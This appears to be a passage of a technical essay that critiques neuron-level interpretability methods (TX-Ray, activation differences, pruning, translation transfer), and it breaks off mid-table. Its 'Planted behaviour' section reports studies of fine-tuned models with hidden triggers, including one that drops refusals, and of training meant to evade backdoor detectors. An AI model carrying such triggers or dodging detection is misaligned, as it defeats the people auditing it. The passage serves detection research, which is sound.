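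Starting weights also make the single-neuron examples harder to interpret. In a talk about the work, *Learning, evaluating and explaining (XAI) transferable text representations*, Rethmeier, Augenstein and Saxena (2020) showed a neuron that preferred just one word. On the slide, they asked whether it had been well initialised, meaning that its random starting weights already suited the word. They labelled a neuron that kept preferring the same word and part of speech "high transfer", but if a neuron had its preference before it learned anything, we can infer little about learning from its stability.

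Neurons of this kind also occur in transformers. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found that the most common type among the recurring neurons it studied responded to one word or word piece and almost nothing else. These neurons were mostly in the first two layers of GPT-2, an early transformer, and often had many near duplicates. If the LSTM also contained duplicates, one of them could stop responding to its word while others in the layer still responded to it.

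Another neuron in the talk changed a great deal, and its slide was labelled "little transfer". Rethmeier and colleagues added an explanation, not in their paper, that training a network to predict the next word produces messy preferences. This seems plausible, because a preference distribution records the input words a neuron responds to, not the words it helps to predict. A neuron that helps to predict "of" may respond to "number", "capital" and "end", which look unrelated unless the reader notices that "of" often follows each of them.

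The researchers also concluded that the network learned parts of speech in the early epochs. Their code compares each part of speech's frequency in the text with its share of activation mass (the sum of recorded activations) at an early and a late stage. An automatic tagger produced the tags, which the researchers describe as noisy in their slides.

A match between those two sets of figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because an untrained network could show it too. Under the winner-takes-all rule, every token contributes exactly one activation to the total. If nouns make up 30% of the tokens, they contribute 30% of the recorded activations, and they will hold about 30% of the mass unless the winning activations on nouns are unusually high or low. Measuring at epoch 0, before any training, or counting how many individual neurons concentrate on one part of speech would settle the question.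 The conclusion may well be right. *Language Models Learn POS First*, a 2018 paper cited in the slides, reached it independently.

### Film reviews with the weights unchanged

When the researchers fed IMDB reviews to the pretrained network, 1,323 neurons had a non-empty distribution on both the reviews and the pretraining text. They treat a small distance between a neuron's two distributions as transfer and a large distance as no transfer, and they describe the overall result as partial generalisation.

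Only the text differed, so a large distance does not show that a neuron is useless in the new domain. A neuron that responds to battle names will have a different list on film reviews simply because they mention fewer battles.

The count of shared neurons is even less informative. It is only 12 below the 1,335 neurons shared between the last epochs on WikiText-2, which is expected because a neuron counts if it is the most active one for even a single token. An untrained LSTM might have about as many shared neurons, since its neurons also respond consistently to particular words. Running one on both texts would have given a useful baseline for both the count and the distances.

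Neuron 877 shows the opposite error. Its distance was low, but the meaning of what it preferred had shifted, and Rethmeier and colleagues describe its transfer as limited. This can easily happen in two ways. First, the words with the most weight can stay the same while the words that reveal the neuron's subject change. Suppose 95% of the weight lies on words such as "the" and "was", whose weights don't change, and the other 5% moves from military terms to film terms. The Hellinger distance is only about 0.22, although a person reading the list would say that its subject had changed. Second, the tokens can stay the same while their meaning changes. For example, "shot" and "cast" are common in both kinds of text, but in a film review they are usually about cameras and actors.

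*Understanding and Analyzing Model Robustness and Knowledge-Transfer in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Saxena, 2024), a master's thesis by one of the TX-Ray researchers, later described the same neuron differently. It reprints the neuron's distributions with a caption that presents them as a demonstration of knowledge transfer. Either description is defensible, because neither the distance nor the plot determines how much of a neuron's old meaning has to survive for the change to count as transfer.

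### Fine-tuning on sentiment

After fine-tuning, all 1,500 neurons in the layer were either shared (675), gained (85) or empty (740).

Rethmeier and colleagues count all 740 neurons as avoided. An avoided neuron must have won a word before fine-tuning, though, and some of the 740 may never have won one on film reviews. In the earlier test on the reviews, 1,323 neurons won words with the pretrained weights, so at most 177 did not. Those 177 include the 85 gained neurons, because a gained neuron wins no words before fine-tuning. That leaves up to 92 neurons that won no words before or after fine-tuning, and at least 648 that won words before but not after. By either count, 648 or 740, about half of the neurons that had won words on the reviews stopped winning them.

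The researchers conclude that training on labels concentrates activation in fewer neurons and forces the network to forget its pretraining. Their figures clearly show the concentration, with the 20 most active neurons holding 83% of the activation mass after fine-tuning. That the network forgets is a further inference, and their method of measurement gives reason to be cautious about it.

The winner-takes-all rule can be especially misleading in an LSTM, where no activation can exceed +1. A few neurons that stay close to +1 on most tokens can leave hundreds of others with empty distributions. In a small worked example in Saxena's thesis, a neuron that reaches 0.963 on one token counts as dead because it is not the most active neuron on any token.

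The classifier's design could also explain why the lists shrank. According to a footnote in the TX-Ray paper, the classifier receives only the hidden state at the end of the review. In pretraining, the network used the hidden state at every token to predict the next word. In fine-tuning, activations on earlier tokens affect the classification only through what the LSTM carries forward to the end. As long as the final state produces the right classification, training no longer rewards the network for responding differently to words such as "battle" and "actor" halfway through a review.

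One could test for forgetting directly by reconnecting the fine-tuned LSTM to its old output layer and measuring how well it still predicts words in WikiText-2. Much worse predictions would support the researchers' interpretation, but they could also occur because the old output layer no longer fits the altered hidden states.

### Four pruning tests

Rethmeier and colleagues also removed, or "pruned", four sets of neurons from the fine-tuned network and recorded how the sentiment scores changed.

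| Neurons removed | Share of activation mass | Change in training score | Change in test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 740 avoided | none | +3.65% | +2.80% |
| 20 least active | very small | −3.79% | 0 |
| 20 most active | 83% | −4.99% | −1.43% |
| 85 gained | 3% | −3.71% | −3.87% |

Removing the 740 avoided neurons, almost half the layer, improved the classifier. The researchers compare this to work on "lottery tickets", small subnetworks that can perform as well as the full network. They conclude that pruning guided by TX-Ray can improve generalisation to the test set.

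Removing the avoided neurons raised the test score, but it raised the training score more, widening the gap between them by 0.85 percentage points. If these neurons had been helping the network memorise its training reviews, removing them should have lowered the training score. They seem more likely to have been adding noise to a classifier that had not yet fitted its training data well, and longer or better-tuned training might have brought the same gain.

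The result also suggests that some of the avoided neurons were still active, because setting a neuron to zero changes nothing if its activation is already zero. If removing these neurons caused the improvement, at least some of them must have been making the verdicts worse.

Removing the 20 least active neurons lowered performance on the training reviews by 3.79%, almost as much as removing the 20 most active, but did not lower it on the test reviews. These neurons may have held details of particular training reviews that don't help with other reviews, though a single pair of numbers is weak evidence for this.

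### Activation mass and importance

In the last two rows of the table, the set of neurons with more activation mass mattered less to the test score. Removing the 20 most active neurons, which held 83% of the mass, lowered the score by 1.43%, while removing the 85 gained neurons, which held 3%, lowered it by 3.87%.

The contrast is weaker, but still present, after accounting for the sets' different sizes. Divided by the number of neurons, the loss is about 0.07% for each of the most active neurons and 0.05% for each gained neuron. A typical highly active neuron may therefore have mattered only slightly more than a typical gained one, although it had nearly 120 times the activation mass. These averages are only a rough guide, because the effects of removing several neurons need not add up. On the training reviews, removing the most active set did more damage than removing the gained set, so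 whether the ranking by mass matches the ranking by damage depends on which score is used.

Why would mass be such a poor guide? One reason is that a neuron affects the output through its activation multiplied by its outgoing weight, and mass ignores the weight. Another is that a constant activation, however high, cannot help to tell one review from another. Here are two invented neurons at the end of a positive and a negative review:

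| | Activation, positive review | Activation, negative review | Outgoing weight | Contribution, positive review | Contribution, negative review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Neuron B | 0.10 | 0.00 | 4.0 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Over these two reviews, neuron A has 19 times as much activation mass as neuron B. Removing neuron A lowers both totals by 0.19, which changes a verdict only if the total was close to the threshold. Removing neuron B eliminates the difference between the reviews.

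A third reason in the TX-Ray experiment is that activation mass sums a neuron's activations over every token of every review, while the classifier receives only the last token's hidden state. A neuron can therefore accumulate mass across hundreds of words and still be irrelevant at the last token.

Research on current models corrects for part of this. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied transformers that divide the neurons of a layer into groups called experts and use only a few of the groups for each token. A component called the router chooses the groups and gives each a weight. For a neuron with activation a(t) on token t, in an expert with routing weight p(t), their importance score is

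importance = √( Σ (p(t) × a(t))² ) × ‖w‖,

where the sum runs over all tokens and ‖w‖ is the overall size of the neuron's outgoing weights. They include the last factor because activation size alone does not fully capture what a neuron contributes. In the invented example it would put neuron B ahead of neuron A, by about 0.40 to 0.27. The score still cannot separate a constant contribution from an informative one: give neuron A an outgoing weight of 0.4 and it comes out ahead again, with no more bearing on the difference between the two reviews than before.

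### Chance and the missing controls

Each figure in the pruning table is a single result. Rethmeier and colleagues report no repeated training runs, error bars or comparison with randomly chosen neurons.

Chance variation in the test reviews is probably a smaller concern than variation between training runs. If the test set was the standard IMDB one of 25,000 reviews, the standard error of a score near 80% is about 0.25 percentage points, well below the 2.44-point difference between the losses for the gained neurons and the most active neurons. Training the same LSTM from other random starting weights would produce different gained neurons, a different top 20 and perhaps a different order of losses, but we can't estimate how different from a single run.

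The lack of a comparison with random sets of neurons weakens the interpretation more. Removing the 85 gained neurons caused a 3.87% loss, which could mean that fine-tuning had recruited them for sentiment. Testing this would mean removing 85 neurons at random from the 675 shared ones, repeating the draw many times, and seeing how often the loss is as large. If removing random sets also causes a loss of about 4%, the gained neurons have no special connection with sentiment. The improvement from removing the avoided neurons needs the same test, because a layer of 1,500 may be too wide for a two-way decision, in which case many ways of halving it could help.

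Later studies of single neurons more often include comparisons with randomly selected neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) suppressed selected neurons in Pythia 410M, a small transformer, and compared the effect on the model's uncertainty with the effect of suppressing 10 random neurons. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) compared groups of neurons linked to rare tokens with random groups in five language models.

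Rethmeier and colleagues were cautious about pruning by the end of 2020. In the talk they called it "forced forgetting" and expected it to make models generalise less well beyond the test set. They said pruning "always hurts" when a small model has many classes to choose from. They cited Saxena's thesis, in which pruning lowered translation scores and did not make the system more robust. They asked whether pruning helps only when a model has far more neurons than its task needs.

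### What later work on transformers adds

No one appears to have published a replication of the three experiments on a transformer, and the TX-Ray code covers only recurrent networks such as the LSTM. The closest work is a study of pretraining in *TopK Language Models* (2025), where Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues also turned each neuron's average activations into a probability distribution over tokens and tracked it across checkpoints.

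Their method differs from TX-Ray's in three important ways. They altered the transformer itself so that all but the last two layers keep only the 64 highest values in the hidden state at each token and set the rest to zero. Each token can therefore count towards the distributions of 64 neurons, whereas in TX-Ray it counts towards only one. They also divided each word's summed activation by the length of the whole text instead of by the number of times the word occurs, which gives frequent words more weight. Finally, they summarised each distribution by its entropy, a measure of how widely the weight is spread, and did not compute distances between checkpoints.

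In ordinary 24-layer transformers, average entropy was about 9.3 to 9.5 in the first layers, fell sharply around layers 5 to 7, and rose to between 8 and 9 near the output. In the altered models, it stayed between 6 and 7 until the last two layers. If entropy was measured with natural logarithms, 9.4 corresponds to an even spread over roughly 12,000 of the vocabulary's 32,000 tokens, and 6.5 to about 670. This matters for applying TX-Ray to today's models, because a winner-takes-all rule would produce a short list of preferred words for each neuron even though a typical neuron in an ordinary transformer responds to too much of the vocabulary for such a list to describe it well.

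Takahashi and colleagues followed one position in the hidden state that came to respond to the word "work". For roughly the first thousand training steps, the response appeared only in the lower layers, but it later appeared in nearly all layers. When they artificially raised the activation while the model wrote a story, the model wrote repeatedly about engines and power plants. This step links a preference to the model's output, and TX-Ray has no equivalent. The study covers only pretraining, so it doesn't address the 740 neurons that became empty in fine-tuning.

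Zhou and colleagues offer a comparison for that stage, although they tracked neurons' importance instead of their preferred words. They ranked each layer's neurons by the score above at successive checkpoints and computed the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means an identical order. In the OLMoE model family, the median correlation was 0.94 between neighbouring pretraining checkpoints but only 0.34 between the first and last, so the small changes added up to a large reordering. Between the pretrained model and the version fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97. In a second family, Instella, the correlation for that step was 0.85, a larger change than in either of the two transitions before it. Later rounds of training barely changed the rankings in either family.

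Fine-tuning thus changed these transformers much less than one would expect from the LSTM's empty distributions. This is partly because the measures differ. A neuron that slips from first place to second loses its whole TX-Ray distribution but hardly moves in a ranking. The tasks also differ, since instruction tuning still requires a model to predict every next token of an answer, while the LSTM had to produce one label per review.

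The gain from pruning has not carried over either. Zhou and colleagues used text from eleven domains to choose the less important half of the expert neurons in six models, removed them, and tested the models on 13 tasks of knowledge and text generation. Performance fell in all six, to between 61% and 88% of the original under one selection rule and between 44% and 86% under the other. When they removed only a tenth of the expert neurons, two models performed slightly better than the original under at least one rule.

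Which neurons seemed dispensable also depended heavily on the text used to choose them. The model Qwen3 scored 0.61 out of 100 on HumanEval, a programming test, after researchers used all eleven domains to choose which half of its expert neurons to remove. It scored 63.41 when they used only the five domains that involve generating text. Rethmeier and colleagues used film reviews both to choose their 740 neurons and to test the pruned network, so the 2.80% gain applies only to that task.

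## Subtracting one model's activations from another's

A preference distribution leaves out every token on which another neuron was more active, and it can't show a change in a neuron's overall strength. Subtraction keeps both kinds of information. A researcher runs the same tokens through the model before and after training, then subtracts the first activation matrix from the second. The resulting difference matrix has one row per token and one column per neuron. The comparison only makes sense if each column stands for the same neuron in both models. That assumption is usually reasonable for a model and its fine-tuned version, but not for two networks trained separately.

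### What each summary hides

A difference matrix is as large as each of the two matrices it is computed from, so researchers reduce each column to a number. The mean difference is the column's average. The mean absolute difference drops the minus signs before averaging. A correlation uses the two original columns to measure whether the neuron's activations rise and fall on the same tokens at both stages. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the usual formula, which subtracts each column's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies the two columns token by token, and averages the products. The result lies between −1 and 1.

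Here are two invented neurons that start out identical:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Neuron A after | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Neuron B after | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Neuron A, difference | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron B, difference | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |

The summaries disagree about which of them changed:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
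| Mean difference | 2 | 0 |
| Mean absolute difference | 2 | 2 |
| Correlation | 1 | −1 |

Neuron B's mean difference is 0 because its rises and falls cancel out, even though it now responds most to the token it used to respond to least. The mean absolute difference detects the changes in both neurons but is the same for each, so it can't distinguish a uniform shift from a complete reversal. The correlation can, but for neuron A it is 1, the same as it would be if nothing had changed, even though the neuron's activation rose by 2 on every token. The correlation would also be 1 if neuron A's activations had become 10, 20, 30 and 40.

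None of the three measures shows where in the text the change occurred. A mean absolute difference of 2 over 1,000 tokens can come from a change of 2 on every token or a change of 2,000 on one. The measures also don't establish that the change matters. The next layer could in principle compensate for neuron A's shift by adjusting its bias, and for neuron B's reversal by also flipping the sign of a weight.

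### A few channels can dominate

Besides the activations of hidden neurons, many researchers subtract the hidden state that a transformer passes from layer to layer, or the outputs of its weight matrices. Each of these is a list of numbers, and a position in any of the lists is called a "channel".

Channels differ enormously in scale. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, while Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model peaked at 30 to 40. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), every transformer examined so far has a few channels that reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical activation, concentrated at a single token position. These channels still stand out after averaging over tokens. In the five models of *LastOPD* (2026), the largest channel's average was 32 to 83 times the median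 channel's.

Ranking channels by absolute difference favours those that had large activations to begin with. If a channel's activation is near 8,000, a 1% change gives a difference of 80, while a channel whose activations lie between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1, even if training completely reverses its response. Dividing each difference by the channel's typical activation before training would correct for this bias, but it would also magnify trivial changes in channels that are nearly always close to zero.

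The same problem affects summaries of a whole layer, such as cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. If a layer has three channels and its activations on some token change from (100, 1, 0) to (100, 0, 1), the two small channels have swapped values, but the cosine similarity is still 0.9999.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that the cosine similarity between old and new activations stayed above 0.96 through fine-tuning on four tasks. When the researchers translated the same activations into sparse features (patterns across many channels, few of which are active at once), the similarity fell as low as 0.557. The lower figure may exaggerate the change, because a feature that switches on at a threshold can flip after a tiny change in the underlying activations. But it is a reason for caution about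 *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025), which found only small differences between the activation patterns of pretrained and fine-tuned models in three families and took this to suggest that the pretrained neurons remain largely reusable. Overall similarity can be high even when the few neurons that a task depends on have changed a lot.

### The difference depends on the text

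Training's effect on whole layers, like its effect on single neurons, can depend on the text. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. On ordinary web text, corresponding layers of the two models were similar at every depth. On prompts that test instruction following, the later layers were much less alike, a difference that a comparison using only web text would have missed.

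Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They studied models fine-tuned to play a guessing game in which the model hides a secret word, with 20 such models for each of four original models. Prompts about the game shifted the activations roughly three to five times as much as neutral prompts did. For Llama-3.3-70B, the median shift was 0.72 on game prompts and 0.18 on neutral ones, on a scale where 1 is the typical spread between neutral prompts in the original model.

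### Moving the channels that differ most

If an ability is stored in the channels whose activations differ most, then moving those channels from one model to another should move the ability. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which is better at mathematics and worse at science in most languages. Both descend from the same pretrained model, so the comparison is between two of its descendants, not between one model's earlier and later states.

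They gave both models the same questions and answers in mathematics and science, in 11 languages, with 1,500 samples for each combination of language and subject. For each channel they computed

d = (1/T) × Σ |a(t) − b(t)|,

where a(t) and b(t) are the channel's activations in the two models on token t, and the sum runs over the T tokens of the answers. This is the mean absolute difference, so it can't distinguish neuron A's kind of change from neuron B's.

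The differences had a heavy tail. About 99% of channels had an average difference below 4.5, while the largest reached about 1,000. The same pattern appeared in every layer and type of module. For each combination of language and subject, Jin and colleagues treated the top 1% of channels (17,505) as specific to that combination. They ranked channels from all layers and modules together, without adjusting for each channel's usual activation size, so the tail probably includes some channels whose activations are generally large.

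They also describe the channels of different abilities as "naturally disentangled". The overlaps support this much better for languages than for subjects. English mathematics shared only 25% of its top channels with Arabic mathematics, but 68% with English science, and the two Arabic subjects shared 81%. In three models derived from LLaMA-2-13B, the overlap between English mathematics, science and programming was 82% to 89%. The overlap expected by chance is 1%. If large channels dominate the ranking, high overlaps would be expected, because the largest channels are much the same in related models whatever the task. In *LastOPD*, two models of the same lineage shared 93% of their largest channels.

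Jin and colleagues moved a channel by shifting the row of weights that produces it in the maths model part of the way toward the corresponding row in the general model. They selected channels using science questions in the nine languages other than English and Chinese. The moved rows made up 4.73% of the model's parameters.

| | Mathematics, English and Chinese (%) | Science, nine other languages (%) |
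|---|---|---|
| General model | 78.0 | 25.5 |
| Maths model | 88.2 | 12.3 |
| Maths model with moved channels | 87.4 | 16.0 |
| Maths model, fine-tuned | 81.2 | 16.7 |
| Maths model with moved channels, then fine-tuned | 85.0 | 19.2 |

Moving the channels closed a little over a quarter of the gap in science and barely reduced performance in mathematics. Three established ways of merging models reached only 13.0% to 13.4% in science. Moving channels before fine-tuning also gave better results in both subjects than fine-tuning alone, although the researchers moved more than twice as many parameters in that run.

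It is less clear that scientific ability transferred. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so random guessing should score about 25%, and the general model did no better than that. The maths model's score of 12.3% suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. The improvement to 16.0% may therefore come partly from answering in the right format or language.

The choice of channels also needs a control. DARE, one of the merging methods, transfers a random selection of weights, but it also enlarges them to compensate for those it leaves out, by a factor of 100 when it transfers 1%. Transferring the same number of randomly chosen channels without enlarging them would be a cleaner comparison. Selection can have made little difference in a second experiment, which combined three LLaMA-2 models, because the best setting used the top 90% of channels for each ability and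 the average score was 41.8, compared with 41.6 for simple merging.

For English and Arabic, only 4% to 6% of the channels with the largest activation differences were also among those whose weights differed most, though the figure exceeded 20% for Hungarian. Jin and colleagues suggest that comparing activations identifies parameters that matter to an ability but that fine-tuning may not have trained well. A simpler possibility is that many of these channels received different inputs. A channel's activation can change because its own weights changed or because something in an earlier layer did. In the second case, transferring the channel's weights doesn't transfer the source of the difference.

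Copying activations instead of weights avoids this difficulty. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared three models before and after training to avoid harmful answers. They ran both versions of each model on the same answers and ranked the hidden neurons by the root mean square difference in their activations, which weights large changes more heavily than the mean absolute difference does. Then, as the earlier version wrote answers, they replaced the activations of its 20,000 top-ranked neurons with those of the safer version at every token. Replacing these activations, which involved between 3% and 6% of the neurons, restored over 90% of the safer version's safety score. Doing the same with randomly chosen neurons, using the same number from each layer, had no effect.

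This is better evidence than the science scores that neurons with large activation differences can matter. It doesn't show where the knowledge is stored, because the safer model has to run alongside and supply the activations. Chen and colleagues also found that many of the same neurons ranked highly when they compared models before and after helpfulness training, but their activation patterns were different. Imposing the helpfulness pattern on the shared neurons made the models less safe, and imposing the safety pattern made them less helpful. A ranking that ignores the sign of a change would make the two kinds of training look much more alike than they are.

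### Reading a difference as words

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* uses the signed mean on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. The researchers took 10,000 passages of web text, ran the first five tokens of each through a model before and after fine-tuning, and subtracted the hidden states in the middle layer. They averaged the differences at each of the five positions separately. Positive and negative differences cancel, so the shifts that remain are those the fine-tuned model makes regardless of the text, like the shift in neuron A.

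They called their method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). It interprets the averaged differences in two ways:

- It turns a difference into a list of words. The logit lens feeds the difference directly into the model's output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Patchscope inserts it into the model while the model processes a prompt that merely repeats tokens, and records which token the model predicts next.
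- It steers the model. The researchers add a multiple of the difference to the hidden state at every token while the fine-tuned model answers an unrelated question.

One model had learned a preference for cats by training only on sequences of numbers. Its word list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee". For a model trained on risky financial advice, the list began with "stocks", "options" and "investments".

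To test whether such clues are useful, the researchers gave them to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model's fine-tuning was about. The 33 fine-tuned models were built on seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most were trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, and the rest were trained to give harmful advice, hide a secret word or express a love of cats. Another AI model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5.

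| | Broad topic right (grade 2 or higher) | Specific details right (grade 4 or higher) |
|---|---|---|
| With ADL, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The researchers suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by favoring cake-related text in every context. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's hidden state along the averaged difference with the original model's value. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of the three, which suggests the shift had been making them worse.

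Mixing one part ordinary text with ten parts fine-tuning data substantially weakened the trace, and with equal parts, no version of the agent averaged above grade 2. In some models, the ordinary text also weakened what the model learned. The broad training that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant left little or no trace, so the researchers warn that narrowly trained models are poor stand-ins for models with ordinary fine-tuning. They also note that AI graders add noise and that the mechanism behind the trace remains unclear.

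A longer description is not necessarily more informative than a word list. Blasi Núñez and colleagues took a network trained to describe a model's activations in sentences and gave it activation differences instead. It named the secret word for most of the word-hiding models, often from tokens that come before the user's prompt, where the activations are the same whatever the user asks. But a check of each model's descriptions for the other models' words showed that the network mentioned "book" for nearly everything, so its mention of "book" for the model that hid that word was weak evidence. On three models trained to give harmful advice, an agent with these descriptions received an average grade of 2.67, compared with 3.55 with ADL and 1.80 with neither.

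### Planted behaviour

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the models' outputs instead of their hidden layers. It lists the tokens whose next-token scores are most often higher in the fine-tuned model on ordinary text. These lists were more informative than ADL's, however much ordinary text the researchers mixed into the fine-tuning data. For a model given 52 false beliefs about what AI training rewards, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, the list contained words related to at least a third of the beliefs. Some beliefs showed up only when the researchers used suitable text. For example, one about colour words in Spanish answers appeared with Spanish or multilingual text.

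In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested ADL, Diff Mining and comparisons of weights on the same models. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to behave normally unless its prompt contained a trigger. In one version, the trigger made the model mention whales in its answers. They then checked how high each method ranked a whale-related word among 72,558 words, without using the trigger. They repeated the test on two models built to evade detection. For one, they penalised the model during training for giving whale words any noticeable probability on normal prompts. For the other, they reordered and rescaled the hidden neurons without changing the model's output.

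| | Original | Penalised | Reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 |
| Best weight comparison | 1 | 1 | 101 |

ADL and Diff Mining depend on the behaviour leaving a trace on ordinary text, and the penalty removed that trace. The weight comparison still worked with the penalty but failed after the reordering. A difference matrix over hidden neurons would have failed after the reordering too, because its columns would no longer match between the two models. The reordering did not affect ADL because ADL uses the hidden state, whose channels stayed in order.

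The researchers also trained a control for each model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. No method ranked whale words highly for the whale model's control, so the high ranks came from the planted answers. Another model stopped refusing harmful requests when a prompt contained its trigger. ADL missed this change, ranking the best refusal word below 1,500th. The weight comparison ranked refusal words near the top, but in one of two training setups it ranked them just as highly for the control, so it had detected training on refusals rather than a trigger that switches them off.

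These results come from one original model and one training run per version, so small differences in rank mean little. The planted examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data, far more than a careful attacker might use.

### Evidence about the training data

When "cake" tops the list on unrelated web text, but not for comparable models trained on other subjects, the training data is the obvious explanation, because the two models differ only in their further training. The list shows the content of that training but not its purpose. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a model openly trained to talk about whales would probably produce the same words as one with a hidden trigger.

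The list doesn't reliably show which earlier knowledge the model reused, because subtraction cancels the activations that the two models share. Suppose a model already knows how ovens work and, after fine-tuning on cake recipes, applies that knowledge through the same neurons with the same activations. Those neurons contribute zeros to the difference matrix, even though they carry the knowledge that transferred.

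The readout relies on earlier learning in that the difference can only be read as "cake" if it points in a direction the model already connects with that word. But the model could make that connection whether it knew a lot about baking or little more than the word itself. One could test this by pretraining two models, one with recipes in its data and one without, and fine-tuning both on the same cake documents. If the model pretrained with recipes learned the new task better but both produced the same word list, the list would not have detected the transfer.

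## Adding up activations along a chain of languages

A researcher can add up each neuron's activations over a whole text and compare the totals, instead of subtracting activations token by token. Saxena did this in a master's thesis that applied TX-Ray, previously used on film reviews, to translation. The thesis was submitted in 2020 and made public in December 2024. Saxena called positive totals "positive knowledge" and negative totals "negative knowledge", and used them to explain why some ways of training gave better translations than others.

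### Four ways to train a translator

The network has an encoder, which processes the English sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation word by word. Each is a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network, a simpler variant of the LSTM, with one layer of 512 neurons. An attention mechanism lets the decoder weight some source words more heavily than others at each step.

Saxena first trained the network to copy 153,430 English sentences, reasoning that it should be able to represent the source language before translating from it. The network then learned to translate into German, French and Spanish in turn, with 40,000 sentence pairs for each, and each stage started with the encoder from the previous one. For comparison, Saxena trained some networks directly on a single language pair, some on copying and then a single language pair, and one on copying and then all three languages jointly.

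The score was BLEU, which compares a system's translation with a reference translation. It uses the share of the system's single words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, that also occur in the reference:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼,

where p₁ to p₄ are the four shares and B lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "my children are hungry and tired today" and the system writes "my children are hungry and sad today". The shares are 6/7, 4/6, 3/5 and 2/4, B is 1, and BLEU is about 0.64. In practice the counts cover the whole test set, and many papers multiply the result by 100.

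| Training | German | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.2013 | 0.2318 | 0.2263 |
| One step | 0.2133 | 0.2256 | 0.2181 |
| Joint | 0.0881 | 0.0903 | 0.0457 |
| Sequential | 0.2133 | 0.2055 | 0.2308 |

German has the same score in two rows because it was the first step of the chain. For Spanish, at the end of the chain, behavioural transfer was 0.0045 relative to direct training and 0.0127 relative to the one-step network. For French, the corresponding values were −0.026 and −0.020.

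### Did French help Spanish?

Saxena attributes the Spanish gain to related languages, since French and Spanish have common roots while German and French do not. That is a reasonable expectation. Longpre and colleagues later found that Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another. Saxena also trained the languages in other orders, so we can check what happened when the related language came immediately before:

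| | Without the related language | With the related language just before |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, starting from English | 0.2181 | 0.2019 |
| Spanish, after German | 0.2002 | 0.2308 |
| French, starting from English | 0.2256 | 0.2005 |
| French, after German | 0.2055 | 0.1846 |

The related language lowered the score in three of the four comparisons. The exception is the order that Saxena judged best and used in the rest of the thesis. The German scores fit the explanation somewhat better, at 0.2133 directly after English and 0.1932 after the two Romance languages, but a longer chain could have caused that drop regardless of the languages in it.

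A more basic difficulty is that, according to the thesis, each stage froze the encoder and passed on nothing else. If so, German training could not have affected French. Every French network after the copying stage would be a new decoder on the same encoder, and the French scores in this table, from 0.1846 to 0.2256, would differ only by chance. With that much chance variation, a Spanish gain of 0.0045 would be too small to interpret.

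### Why joint training failed

Saxena suggests that 40,000 sentences were too few for one network to learn three languages at once, and that the languages pulled its weights in different directions. Joint training doesn't always fail, however. In *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild*, Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019) trained one model on 103 languages and over 25 billion examples and reported effective transfer.

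The joint network's low score may be partly due to a missing language token. Multilingual systems usually put an artificial token at the start of the input to name the target language. Saxena describes this as standard in the background chapter but doesn't mention it in the account of the joint experiment. Without the token, the network would have seen the same English sentence with three different translations and had no way to tell which one to produce. If it translated well but picked the language at random, about a third of its word sequences would match the reference translations, and BLEU would be about a third of normal. A third of the direct networks' average is 0.073, and the joint network scored 0.078 on the combined test set.

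That match could be a coincidence. For "I like May the best of all the months", the joint network's output was a string of Spanish words such as those for "overdose", "meadow" and "watery". The output was in the right language but didn't translate the sentence, which is a worse failure than choosing the wrong language.

### Totals as knowledge

To explain the scores, Saxena ran each trained encoder on the English test sentences and added up every neuron's activations:

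M(j) = Σ a(j, t),

where a(j, t) is the activation of neuron j on token t and the sum runs over all tokens. The result, which Saxena calls the mass activation matrix, is a list of 512 numbers. The sum of the positive ones is the network's "positive knowledge", the sum of the negative ones is its "negative knowledge", and the two together are its "overall knowledge".

Here are the overall totals in millions, with BLEU in brackets:

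| Training | German | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
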